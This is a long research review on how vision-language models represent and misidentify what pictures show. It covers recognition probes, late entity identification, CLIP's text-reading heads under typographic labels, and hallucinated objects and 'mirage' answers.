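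A direct test on kinds could use clear photographs of cows where one expects horses, such as under a rider in a show-jumping arena, each paired with a picture of a horse in the same position. When the model calls a cow a horse, the researcher could apply a probe for animal kind to the image tokens over the animal and to the final prompt-token state, then patch each of these from the cow run into the horse run.

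Li and colleagues' steering would be especially useful if the model answers in its own words. The researcher would learn the direction from other conflicts, such as unusual colours, and apply it unchanged to every picture. If steering only suppressed the expected answer, the model should replace "horse" with a mixture of "donkey", "deer" and "cow". If "horse" became "cow" in pictures of cows and "camel" in pictures of camels, the states must have differed between the animals before steering.

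## Recognising something without naming it or recalling facts about it

Suppose the cow at dusk is a famous prize-winner called Duchess, and someone shows a VLM her photograph and asks which farm she comes from. To answer, the model usually has to tell Duchess apart from other animals, classify her as a cow, retrieve her name, and recall the farm that its training text linked with that name. A failure at any of these four steps can lead the model to give the wrong farm.

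A model can also have some of these abilities without the others. It might distinguish Duchess from every other cow in a hundred photographs without knowing her name, or call her a cow without being able to distinguish her from the rest of the herd. It might also name her correctly but get her farm wrong.

### Sorting wrong answers by where they fail

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLM's answers about a photograph of Mukden Palace in Shenyang, China. When asked what country the complex is in, the model answered "In Beijing". When asked whether the picture showed Mukden Palace, it said the picture showed the Forbidden City. The model apparently recognised a Chinese imperial palace but gave it another palace's name and location. It could have made the same mistake and still correctly answered "China", so a correct answer about the country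 doesn't prove that the model recognised the palace. In the paper's other example, a VLM confirmed that a picture showed a pale tussock moth but placed the species on the East Coast of North America, when it is native to Europe and Asia.

The researchers tested four open-weight VLMs of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They used 4,863 questions from PopVQA, which covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 questions about plant and animal species from iNaturalist. They had already removed every question that any of the models could answer from a blank white picture.

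To pass the recognition check, a model had to answer yes to the true name and no to three wrong names from the same broad group, such as other mammals for a mammal. If a model passed but had answered the original question wrongly, the researchers repeated the question with the true name in it. The table gives the range across the four models, except for correct answers, where it gives the best model's result.

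| Outcome | Species questions | PopVQA questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised, and answered correctly | At most 20.8% | At most 34.9% |
| Failed the recognition check | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognised, but correct only when the question gave the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognised, but wrong even with the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

Most of the errors therefore come after recognition. When a model recognised something but answered a question about it wrongly, supplying the name corrected at most about 30% of the errors on species and 36% on PopVQA. In the remaining cases, the model may never have learned the fact, and a better connection between picture and name would not help.

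The recognition check can be too lenient. If the three wrong names offered for Mukden Palace were those of a bridge, a cathedral and a tower, a model that had identified the image only as a Chinese palace could pass. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass with a representation too coarse for the follow-up question.

The check can also be too strict. A model that gives each of the four answers correctly 90% of the time, independently, passes only $0.9^4 = 66\%$ of the checks. A more important problem is that the check depends on a name. A model might distinguish Mukden Palace from the Forbidden City in every photograph and still answer "no", because nothing in its training connected the details it uses with the words "Mukden Palace". A failed check shows that the model went wrong somewhere between the picture and the name, but not that it failed to tell the palace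 apart from others.

### Why image tokens predict recognition and prompt tokens predict success

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained probes to predict these outcomes before the model began its answer. They scored the probes by the area under the precision–recall curve, multiplied by 100. A random detector scores roughly the percentage of positive cases, so each outcome has its own baseline. The table shows the linear probes' scores, averaged over the four models.

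| What the probe predicts | Final image token | Last eight prompt tokens | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the thing | 86.7 | 79.4 | 74.5 |
| Whether recognition failed because of a degraded picture | 97.0 | 65.9 | 31.4 |
| Whether the model will answer correctly | 36.0 | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether supplying the name would correct the error | 33.2 | 52.3 | 49.8 |

The order of the prompt probably explains the contrast between recognition and success. Image tokens that come before the question can't depend on it. Recognition doesn't depend on the question either, so these tokens' states are a good place to look for it. But success can vary with the question. A model may correctly name the country a palace is in but not its builder, yet a probe on the image tokens has to make the same prediction for both questions. The last prompt tokens can combine the question with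 information from the image. They are worse for recognition, perhaps because they mainly keep information relevant to the question.

The 97.0 is less impressive than it looks, because a probe can separate the two groups of pictures by detecting damage. The researchers made one group by blurring, compressing and shrinking pictures and adding noise until the model stopped recognising what they showed. The other group was undamaged pictures of things the model hadn't recognised in the first place. The researchers warn against extending the result to natural visual failures.

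The last row's score of 33.2 is hard to interpret, because a probe with no useful information should score near 49.8. Even the best probe for this distinction, a small transformer on the prompt tokens, reached only 53.5. It is hard to determine from the states before the answer whether a model lacks a fact or knows it but fails to recall it from the picture.

These probes also predict only whether the model recognises something. A direction that tracks how famous a building looks could predict this fairly well without distinguishing one palace from another.

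### Matching things that have no name

A matching task can test whether a model tells things apart without asking it to name them. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked a point in one picture and asked models which of four marked points in a second picture corresponded to it. Guessing would score 25%. Some points had familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others didn't, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. Further tests contrasted stars and circles with computer-generated squiggles, and celebrities with AI-generated faces.

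The researchers also chose a candidate without using the model's answer, by comparing the image-token states at the first point with those at each of the four candidates and picking the most similar. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| What the model had to match | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning in words | Comparison of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
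| Object parts without names | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Celebrities | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

The squiggles give the clearest evidence that the model represents visual detail it doesn't use in its answers. Its hidden states were enough to match 86% of them, but its direct answers were right only 57% of the time. Reasoning in words made its answers less accurate, which Shahgir and colleagues attribute to inaccurate descriptions of shapes that no ordinary word fits.

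However, the groups differ in more than names. Two squiggles resemble each other more than a star resembles a circle, and the hidden-state comparison was also less accurate for squiggles. For faces, the gap between the hidden-state comparison and the model's better answer was almost the same for celebrities (7.6 points) as for strangers (8.4), although the difference between the two groups was larger in the smaller Qwen models. The researchers also report the hidden-state comparison at its best layer, which slightly overstates its accuracy.

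A training experiment avoids the first problem because the shapes stay the same. Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL-2B arbitrary names for the squiggles, with training that never required it to match shapes between two images. Its matching accuracy rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with random strings of characters, 70.2% with human names and 86.0% with names of ordinary objects, such as "cup". Gemma 3 4B also improved with all three kinds of name, but most with random strings. This is good evidence that a name makes existing visual information easier to use. Some of the gain may have come from practice with squiggles, and training on the same pictures without names would show how much.

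A model doesn't need a name to match pictures, however. When the researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter model directly on matching, using 1,000 pairs of pictures, it matched 98.7% of new squiggles of the same complexity. It also matched 90.5% of moderately complex mazes, up from 28.6%, although the training included no mazes.

This account predicts that a model will have little difficulty using a visible difference between a cow and a horse, because both words are familiar. It predicts more difficulty in telling Duchess from another cow of the same breed if they differ only in a patch on the flank that nobody has a word for.

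### A word and a picture that training never joined

*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which the image encoder and the language model have each learned a concept, but the training that joins them leaves it out. The researchers trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B using an encoder that had been trained only to classify photographs, without captions. From the data used to join the encoder to the language model, they removed image–text pairs involving a few concepts, including pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes. The encoder had already learned all of these as classes, and the language model had already learned the words for them.

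The combined model named the missing concept in 21.5% of test pictures (95% interval 12% to 33%), compared with 87.3% when training included all the concepts. The corresponding figures for a much smaller captioning model, with 210 million parameters, were 1.2% and 84.0%.

The model named the toothbrush correctly, but it described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust and a filling, and called an umbrella a colourful kite. The score counts an answer as correct only when it contains the expected word, so the pizza and the umbrella are both failures. The pizza description suggests that the model had roughly the right kind of object and lacked only its name, while "kite" is the wrong kind altogether. Sorting the failures into these two groups would show whether the missing training pairs mostly left the model unable to name objects or unable to recognise what kind of object they are.

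Gideoni and colleagues blame a mismatch in how vision and language models arrange concepts. Let $v$ stand for a concept's vector in the vision model and $w$ for its vector in the language model, and let $T$ be a linear map that training fits to connect them. Suppose that the vision model represents a zebra as a horse plus stripes. If $T$ has learned horses and stripes but never seen a zebra, then

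$$T(v_{\text{zebra}}) = T(v_{\text{horse}}) + T(v_{\text{stripes}}) = w_{\text{horse}} + w_{\text{stripes}}$$

Suppose a vision model's vector for "zebra" is the sum of its vectors for "horse" and "stripes", and a linear map converts those two vectors into the language model's vectors for the same concepts. The map then converts the zebra vector into the sum of the language model's "horse" and "stripes" vectors. If the language model's vector for "zebra" is not that sum, the map produces the wrong vector, even though both models have a vector for "zebra".

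The researchers checked how well the arrangements match by testing both kinds of model on analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", using pictures instead of words for the vision models. The text models placed the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and the vision models less than 45%. But some of these analogies link capitals with countries, which are hard to photograph, so the result is weak evidence of whether the arrangements match for things that are easy to photograph, such as pizzas and zebras.

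Gideoni and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist at any scale, because pictures and text contain different information. The results on held-out concepts offer little support for that part of the argument. The larger model did better than the small ones, though it also differed from them in other ways, and an ordinary failure to generalise from too few examples could produce the same errors. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't shown that repairing the mismatch removes such failures. Missing image-caption pairs are a more plausible explanation for failures on Mukden Palace, if captions rarely name it, than on a cow, because a standard VLM has seen a great many captioned cows.

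### A known name without its facts

A model may fail to use what it knows about a thing even when it can name that thing in a picture. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (EMNLP 2025), Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues tested seven VLMs on everyday objects, foods, landmarks and handwritten digits. They kept a question only if the model could identify the thing in the picture and answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They dropped questions the model could answer from an uninformative picture, such as random pixels.

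The models answered 84.7% of the remaining questions correctly when given the name and an uninformative picture, but only 42.1% when given the real picture and no name. The gap was largest for handwritten digits, where a typical question was "the digit in the image + 17 =". Accuracy on these fell from 98.7% to 31.3%, although the models could identify the digits and the questions required no encyclopaedic facts. The models seem to have difficulty with any further step that starts from something seen, not only with recalling facts about famous things.

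Part of the gap comes from how the questions were selected. They had to pass a test that included the name, which favours the condition that uses the same wording. Luck alone is very unlikely to explain the result for digits, but "halved" probably overstates the drop for these models in general.

A linear probe on layer 20 of one LLaVA model predicted whether the model would fail to connect a picture to a fact. It was between 92.6% and 99.3% accurate on the four sets, where always guessing the more common outcome would score between 52.8% and 81.5%. On OK-VQA, a benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge, it reached only 64.3%, compared with 51.3% for the same guessing strategy. The probe may have partly learned which landmarks and foods the model tends to fail on, and this would not carry over to new questions. Its accuracy also does not show that the model's hidden state contains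 the missing fact.

### Recognition that comes too late

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced PopVQA and proposed that a VLM uses so many layers to identify who or what is in the picture that too few remain for recalling a fact. The researchers tested each model only on things it had named correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly when given the name and 27.6% when shown the picture. The gap was smaller for Qwen2-VL, at 47.6% and 43.3%. When the researchers asked for the spouse or parent of the person shown, a common mistake was to give that person's own name. In these cases the model had retrieved the person's name but not the relative's.

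To find when identification happens, researchers ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on two pictures, such as one of the basketball player LeBron James and one of the Spotify logo. At a chosen layer, they replaced the image-token states in the first run with those from the second and asked what the picture showed. When they did this at any layer up to 14 of 32, the model always named the second picture's subject. The answers switched around layer 20, and beyond layer 25 the model reliably named the first picture's subject. The identity therefore leaves the image tokens mostly between layers 14 and 25, though the model may have gathered some information earlier.

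But some pictures don't need that much processing. In another experiment, the researchers froze the image-token states at an early layer and let the later layers, up to layer 20, see only these frozen states. Two LLaVA-MORE models, which use a newer language model, could still identify between 30% and 50% of the things they normally identified, even when the freeze began at the first layer. By the measure that Cohen and colleagues used, the loss of facts was no smaller for these early-identified things, as it should have been if late recognition causes the loss. In the model with a CLIP encoder, using a picture lowered accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for early-identified things and 15.4 for the others.

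When given the name, the model was also more accurate about things it identified early, at 44.2% compared with 34.7% for the others. When given the picture instead, it kept 59% of that accuracy for the early group and 55% for the others. In the model with a SigLIP encoder, the corresponding shares were 56% and 50%. Early identification may therefore help a little, but it clearly doesn't close the gap between names and pictures.

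Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) propose a more specific mechanism in *Too Late to Recall*. When a language model processes the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", small networks in its early layers retrieve associated facts, such as "Argentina", at the positions of those words. If the model is given a picture instead and identifies the glacier only in its middle layers, it has already passed the layers that would have retrieved the country.

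Of 14 VLMs, 11 did worse with pictures than the language models they came from did with text, counting only things the VLMs had identified. Where no separate language model existed, the comparison was with the same VLM given text. LLaVA-MORE's score fell from 41% with text to 23% with pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell only from 30% to 28%, a difference that could be chance on 1,000 questions. Gemma 3 12B scored 40% with both.

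Venhoff and colleagues then tested the mechanism in three ways:

- They estimated which parts of each model affected correct answers. For names in text, the early layers at the name's position mattered in every language model. For pictures, the matching early layers mattered in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but not in three LLaVA models.
- They trained probes on the question tokens to identify which of 50 ImageNet classes a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor until the middle-to-late layers. In the other two it was high from the start.
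- They copied the output of the early small networks from a language model reading the name into the LLaVA models. This corrected 35% of the questions that the VLM had got wrong and its language model right. Copying it to random positions corrected 16%.

The copying experiment is the best evidence that the early layers matter, but the comparison with random positions makes that evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. The researchers chose the position where they estimated the copied states would move the VLM's output most towards the language model's answer, while the baseline used random positions. Even with the position chosen this way, about two thirds of the errors remained.

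The two groups of experiments are easier to reconcile if "late recognition" means that the information becomes usable late. Both included LLaVA-MORE. Cohen and colleagues showed that its image tokens often identify a celebrity or landmark from the first layer, while the probes on its question tokens found little about ImageNet classes until much later. The image tokens may contain the information early, but in a form unlike the states that a written name produces, so the early layers don't use it to retrieve facts. This would also explain why early identification helped so little.

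The vocabulary readout gives a further reason to separate identity from name. In one example from Shahgir and colleagues, an image token over the singer Jungkook's face in Gemma 3 12B doesn't have his name as its top word until about layer 34 of 48, and in deeper layers the top word becomes "BTS", his group. The probes could read classes in the same model from the beginning. The two results come from different pictures and methods, and the readout often misses information in early layers. Still, a state can apparently contain enough information to distinguish what is pictured many layers before the name becomes its top word.

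If the missing name is the problem, reasoning in words should help, because the model can write the name and then read it as text. It raised Pixtral-12B from 36% to 48%, above the 45% its language model reached with the same instruction, although LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by one point. But it also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 28% to 43%, even though that model supposedly recognises things early and had almost no gap to close. Reasoning in words must therefore do more than compensate for late recognition.

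### Individual, kind or name

Matching unknown faces is the closest these experiments come to tracking an individual without a name. Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states matched 74% of strangers across different poses and lighting, so they encode more than the category "face". They encode a distinctive appearance, though, so an identical twin would presumably produce nearly the same states. If the states refer to one twin and not the other, it is because that twin was in front of the camera, not because of how the model describes or classifies the person.

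There is less evidence that models recognise a kind of thing without naming it, and it comes mostly from examples such as the pizza. Names seem to matter mainly because they help the model use information it already has. Giving a squiggle a name made it easier to match, and when the question included a name, the model recalled facts that it did not recall from the picture alone.

When a model calls Mukden Palace the Forbidden City, its image tokens might represent only a Chinese palace, leaving the model to give the most famous name as the likeliest answer. Or the tokens might distinguish the two palaces, with the model still giving the wrong name. To test this, a researcher could show the model one photograph of Mukden Palace and ask it to pick out a second one from among photographs of the Forbidden City taken from similar angles, then make the same choice by comparing hidden states. If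 the comparison finds the right photograph and the model's answer does not, the next step is to teach the model the name "Mukden Palace" from a few captioned photographs and ask again which city the palace is in. An answer of "Shenyang" would mean that the model already had the fact and lacked only the link from the picture to the name.

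## Answers that follow words in the image or the question

A name can help a model use what it already represents about a picture, but a wrong name can mislead it. If a photo of a cow includes a sign that reads HORSES, or the question is "What breed is this horse?", the model can base its answer on the word "horse" without using the animal's shape. Its internal states at the image positions showing the animal might still represent a cow.

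### When a label beats the object

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues put a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues called this "reading first, looking later". The same paper cites SCAM, a benchmark of real photographs with misleading text. The text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

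CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of an apple". A confident wrong answer doesn't mean that the apple has vanished from the picture's vector. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 for the iPod caption and 0.25 for the apple caption (invented figures), and $\tau$, the sharpness setting in CLIP's loss, is 0.01. Then

$$P(\text{iPod}) = \frac{e^{0.30/0.01}}{e^{0.30/0.01} + e^{0.25/0.01}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5}} = 0.993$$

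The vector is nearly as close to "apple" as to "iPod", yet CLIP gives "iPod" a probability of over 99%.

Goh and colleagues linked the error to units in CLIP that they called *multimodal neurons*, which respond both to a thing and to its written name. Their best-known example responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man.

If this neuron represents spiders, its response to a card with only the word on it is an error, and if it represents the word, the error is its response to a photograph of a spider with no lettering. If it represents a topic, roughly "this picture has to do with spiders", all these responses are correct. CLIP's training seems to favour the topic, because the captions of all these pictures would probably contain "spider". By that standard, a response for "iPod" to the labelled apple is also correct, since a good caption might well mention the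 label. The mistake is to treat a match with a caption as a judgement about what kind of thing the object is.

Words with two meanings could help show whether a neuron represents a word or a topic. Suppose a neuron responds to photographs of bats, the animals, and to the written word "bat". A researcher could put the word in a cave scene and in a baseball stadium. The neuron should respond about equally in both scenes if it represents the word, but more weakly in the stadium if it represents the topic.

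### Switching off the parts that read

To find out where CLIP picks up written words, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, used photographs of 100 kinds of object and printed the name of a different kind at a random place on each photograph. Each picture's object label and word label therefore always differed, which avoids the main weakness of probing correctly identified pictures.

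CLIP's encoder has an extra position, the class token, which gathers information from the patches into a summary of the picture. Hufe and colleagues trained two linear probes on its state at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. The word probe did poorly in the first half of the encoder, then improved sharply, and was over 99% accurate at the last layer in all the models they tested. The object probe improved gradually over the layers.

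The word can reach the class token only through attention. For each attention head, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of the class token's attention to the patches fell on the lettering. A few heads, all in the second half of the encoder, scored far higher than the rest. In the smallest model, the highest-scoring head also gave the patches more attention when an ordinary photograph contained a watermark or copyright notice, so text not meant as an attack can activate it too.

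Hufe and colleagues then stopped these heads, at most about 10% of the heads in any model, from contributing to the class token. Accuracy at naming the objects in the labelled pictures rose by 17 to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on unlabelled pictures changed by less than one point. Switching off heads adds no information about the object, so if CLIP now classifies the object as an apple, the information it uses to do so must come from the picture through the remaining heads.

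Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, examined what such heads respond to. They trained a separate *sparse dictionary* for each head, which breaks the head's output into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features responded to pictures that looked alike, such as those of Siamese cats, and others to pictures that shared only lettering. In heads dominated by lettering features, the researchers redirected all the class token's attention away from the patches. The table gives average accuracy at naming the object for five CLIP models.

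| Pictures | Original model | Text-reading heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects with sticky notes (Disentangling) | 45.6% | 82.4% |
| Everyday objects with sticky notes (PAINT) | 55.1% | 70.9% |
| Mixed real and synthetic labels (RTA-100) | 55.1% | 69.9% |
| No added text (ImageNet-100) | 81.5% | 80.5% |

Suppressing randomly chosen heads from the same layers was much less reliable. Over 20 draws for each model, the average change in accuracy on labelled pictures ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points, and accuracy on pictures without labels fell by 4 to 12 points.

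The heads respond to lettering even when it is unreadable. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real words with scrambled, letter-like shapes, the ranking of the heads stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in the smallest model and 0.79 in a larger one. In the smallest model, some heads may not be specific to text, since scoring the heads with a blank or solid border predicted the effect of switching them off about as well as scoring them with words did.

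Single features inside these heads can be much more specific. In a test with 100 different words, 69% of the text features in the smallest model's last layer had the same word on at least five of the ten pictures that activated them most. Whether a network represents the thing, the word or the topic may therefore depend on which part of the network is examined. A head can respond to lettering in general and a feature within it to one written word, while a later unit combines that word with the thing's appearance.

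VLMs are harder to correct in this way. Their decoders usually receive the vectors for all the patches instead of the class token, so they can read the lettering directly. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) claims "substantial gains" for VLMs under typographic attack. The dictionary experiments support a more modest claim. Switching off the text-reading heads in the encoder slightly improved Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL and made no difference to InternVL3.5. In a comparison on 3,166 questions at each level of difficulty, switching off random heads from the same layers helped about as much on the easy and medium questions. Switching off the text-reading heads did better only on the hardest questions, by 28 answers.

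These results leave open whether a VLM's image tokens over an object still encode what the object is when the answer follows a label. For the cow beside the HORSES sign, a researcher could replace the image tokens over the sign with those from a photograph of the same fence without the sign. If the model's answer changed from "horse" to "cow", the tokens over the animal had contained enough information to identify it.

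### A lamp that isn't there

A question can also name something the picture doesn't show. One person tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 39 photographs and 13 categories of object, and posted the results on a forum in July 2026. For each photograph, the model got a yes-or-no question about an absent object, such as "Is there a lamp in this image?" It said yes all 39 times. It also said yes all 39 times when the object was there, so its answers gave no information about whether the object was present.

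The experiment read the image tokens with the *Jacobian lens*, a vocabulary readout that Anthropic developed for language models. The lens estimates how a small change to a hidden state would affect the words the model produces, at that position or later, and averages this effect over many inputs. If the matrix $\bar J_\ell$ describes the average effect of changes at layer $\ell$ on the top layer, the score for a word $w$ is

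$$s_w = e_w^\top \bar J_\ell\, h_i^\ell$$

where $e_w$ is the word's row in the vocabulary matrix. Without $\bar J_\ell$, this is the score the logit lens uses. De Senneville and colleagues' probe contains a similar matrix, but they calculate theirs for one fixed question.

The table shows the median rank of an object's name at the image tokens, out of 32,000 vocabulary entries.

| Object | Median rank |
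|---|---|
| In the picture | 16 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 |
| Absent and not named | 430 |

The logit lens also gave different results for the two groups, with a median rank of about 11 for objects in the picture and 282 or worse for absent ones. But at the position where the answer begins, the preference for "yes" over "no" developed almost identically for both. It began to grow around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20.

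The result changed when the question named two objects, as in "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?" The model was asked about each pair in both orders and answered 77 of 78 questions correctly, if "Dalmatian" counts as "dog". Its one mistake was calling a phone a car.

The forum post concludes that the model has the evidence, but a bias toward answering "yes" overrides it. This explanation resembles the constant offset that Zhou found in construction scenes, and it fits the results well. But the results don't show that LLaVA represents the lamp as absent. The model can choose between a lamp and a dog by picking the stronger of two signals, but to answer "no" it needs a threshold below which a signal is too weak. A rank of 111 still puts "lamp" in the top 0.4% of the vocabulary, so even the weaker signal may be above any threshold the model applies.

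The experiment also exchanged the lens directions for two words in the states at the input positions. After a swap of "dog" and "cat", the model described a Dalmatian as a "cat with black and white spots standing on grass". Swapping two unrelated words at the same strength had no effect. This suggests that the kind of animal and its markings are partly separate in these states. However, a full exchange only produced a tie between the two animals, and the answer changed at 1.25 to 1.5 times that strength. Replacing "car" with "plane" also made the model describe a sky that wasn't in the photograph, so an inserted word can affect the rest of the description.

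This is one small forum study of one older model, and the constant "yes" doesn't generalise. Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly answered most of RePOPE's questions about whether an object was present when the pictures were clear.

### The question inside the image tokens

In the forum experiment, naming the absent object in the question improved the object's median rank from 430 to 111. The question could influence the image tokens because it came before the image.

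In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick studied this influence in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They gave the models a question such as "What shapes are above the green square?" followed by a picture of three coloured shapes. They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict, from the image tokens over a shape, whether the question asked about that shape. In Qwen, probe accuracy was close to chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late ones.

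They repeated this with three control prompts: an empty one, a description of all the shapes in the picture, and a description of three shapes that weren't in it. The probes stayed at chance in every layer. If the pictures were properly balanced, this had to happen, because nothing in the input indicated which shape the question would be about. The controls mainly confirm that the pictures alone didn't reveal the answer.

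The model's information about which shape the question concerns also affects its answer. The researchers calculated the average difference between a shape's internal states when the question was about that shape and when it was not, then added this difference to the image tokens over other shapes. They tested this on 1,000 examples per task that the model had originally answered correctly. When the model had to count green shapes, adding the difference to a shape of another colour could change the answer from 1 to 2. The interventions succeeded about 60% of the time for counting questions and almost always for yes/no and spatial questions. Adding random directions instead worked less well. The differences came from simple drawings but also worked on 100 photographs.

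The yes/no questions are especially relevant to the lamp. The model correctly said no when asked "Is there a circle shape?" about a picture without a circle. It said yes when the researchers inserted a direction that marked one of the other shapes as the one in question. This direction was an average over many shapes and questions, so it probably contained little information about circles. A model could therefore falsely report an object because its internal state marks something in the image as what the question asks about, even while it represents the shape itself correctly.

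A question can also strengthen the model's representation of particular properties. With a prompt to focus on shape, Qwen's image tokens moved further along the direction for each object's own shape, and a prompt about colour had the same effect for colour. When a question picked out one object, the representation of that object's shape and colour became stronger in the late layers, while that of properties missing from the picture changed little. But the question didn't mention those missing properties, so we can't tell from this result whether asking about a lamp makes "lamp" stronger when the picture has none, though the forum experiment suggests that it does.

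These findings make image tokens harder to interpret when the text comes first. If "What breed is this horse?" precedes a photograph of a cow, a readout of "horse" from the tokens over the animal may come from the question. Putting the question after the image rules this out, so any "horse" readout there must come from the picture or from text that preceded it.

### Answers without an image

VLMs often confidently answer questions about a picture when none is provided, a behaviour Asadi and colleagues (2026) named a *mirage*. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked whether something similar happens when the picture is present, and whether they could detect it from the model's hidden states.

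The researchers ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response to the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, said it couldn't answer. They discarded ambiguous cases. To keep a probe from learning the topic, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels.

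The main results cover Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on three benchmarks: radiology questions (VQA-RAD), university-level questions in many subjects (MMMU-Pro) and expert medical questions (MedXpertQA). The *linear probe* in the table uses hidden states from the run with the image. The *difference probe* uses those states minus the hidden states from the run without the image. The *text classifier* uses only the words and word pairs in the model's response. All three were trained on the matched pairs, and guessing would score 50%.

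| Model and benchmark | Linear probe | Text classifier | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

The difference probe's high scores may be misleading, because the run without the image also determines the label. If the states from that run include the model's response, the probe can score well just by detecting whether the model declined to answer.

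The linear probe avoids this problem, but its scores are modest. Ben-Levi and colleagues say that it beat the text classifier for every model, benchmark and part of the network. Their own results contain one exception, a probe on Ovis's feed-forward networks that scored 63.3% on MedXpertQA, below the classifier's 66.7%. That set had only 18 examples, too few for either figure to be reliable. The classifier is very simple, and a better one might find more in the wording of the responses.

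The probes draw a narrower distinction than the word "mirage" suggests. A response counts as mirage-like if the model would have said much the same without the picture, even if it used the picture. For example, a model that counts the legs of an ostrich in a photograph and answers "two" would get this label if it also answers "two" without the photograph. The probes therefore separate cases in which the model's answer matches the one it would give without the picture from cases in which it has no answer without the picture.

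Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage: *textual biases*, where the model answers from the question alone, and *spurious images*, where it builds false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it. They base this on differences between the benchmarks. Their probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where another model judged that 2,909 of the 2,969 questions with mirage-like responses needed the image, compared with 1,139 of 1,975 on MMMU-Pro.

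They also measured how much the text of a question $Q$ helps the model reach the correct answer $a^*$, compared with an uninformative prompt $Q_\emptyset$:

$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD, the average was −0.41, so the question made the correct answer about 34% less probable. Since the text doesn't lead to the correct answer on VQA-RAD, the researchers suggest that the model relies on imagined visual content.

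A model can answer from the text alone and still have a negative PHI, because PHI covers only the correct answer. Suppose a model says yes to "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" whatever the scan shows. When the scan is clear, the question text makes the correct answer, "no", less probable, so PHI is negative. LLaVA's behaviour with the lamp would produce the same pattern.

Two further results give little support to the idea of a spurious image. The researchers detected no mirage signal in the image encoder or the projection network, so any false picture would have to form in the decoder. They also trained probes separately on questions that needed the image, to try to isolate one kind of mirage, but accuracy didn't improve. They present the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis and say that testing it will require interventions.

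### What an absent object leaves to represent

When a model calls a cow a horse, the cow causes the image states and the answer misdescribes that cow. But if the model reports a lamp in a room without one, there is no lamp to cause those states and no object that the answer misdescribes.

Such answers are difficult for any theory on which a state represents its present cause. When the model reports a lamp that isn't there, its "lamp" state still has causes, such as the word in the question, the usual contents of bedrooms in the training data or, if there is an image, a bedside table. If the state represents one of these, the theory counts it as correct, because the word is in the question and the table is in the room. A theory on which a state represents the dominant source of its information has the same problem, since that source can't be a lamp.

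Theories based on function do better. If training kept the state because it helped the model respond to lamps in past pictures, the state can falsely represent that a lamp is present. This explains how the state can be about lamps as a kind, but it can't be about a particular lamp, because there isn't one for it to pick out.

Representing that something is missing raises a similar problem. A missing lamp reflects no light into the camera, so any state that means "no lamp" has to arise from the walls, table and dog that the picture does show. If a state represents whatever is presently causing it, this one would be about those things instead. A weak "lamp" signal doesn't automatically represent absence either, just as a thermometer at room temperature doesn't represent the absence of a fire. On a theory like Millikan's, whether the signal represents absence would depend on how later layers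 use it. In the forum experiment, the weak signal never led LLaVA to answer "no", which is some reason to say that it meant only "less like a lamp than like a dog".

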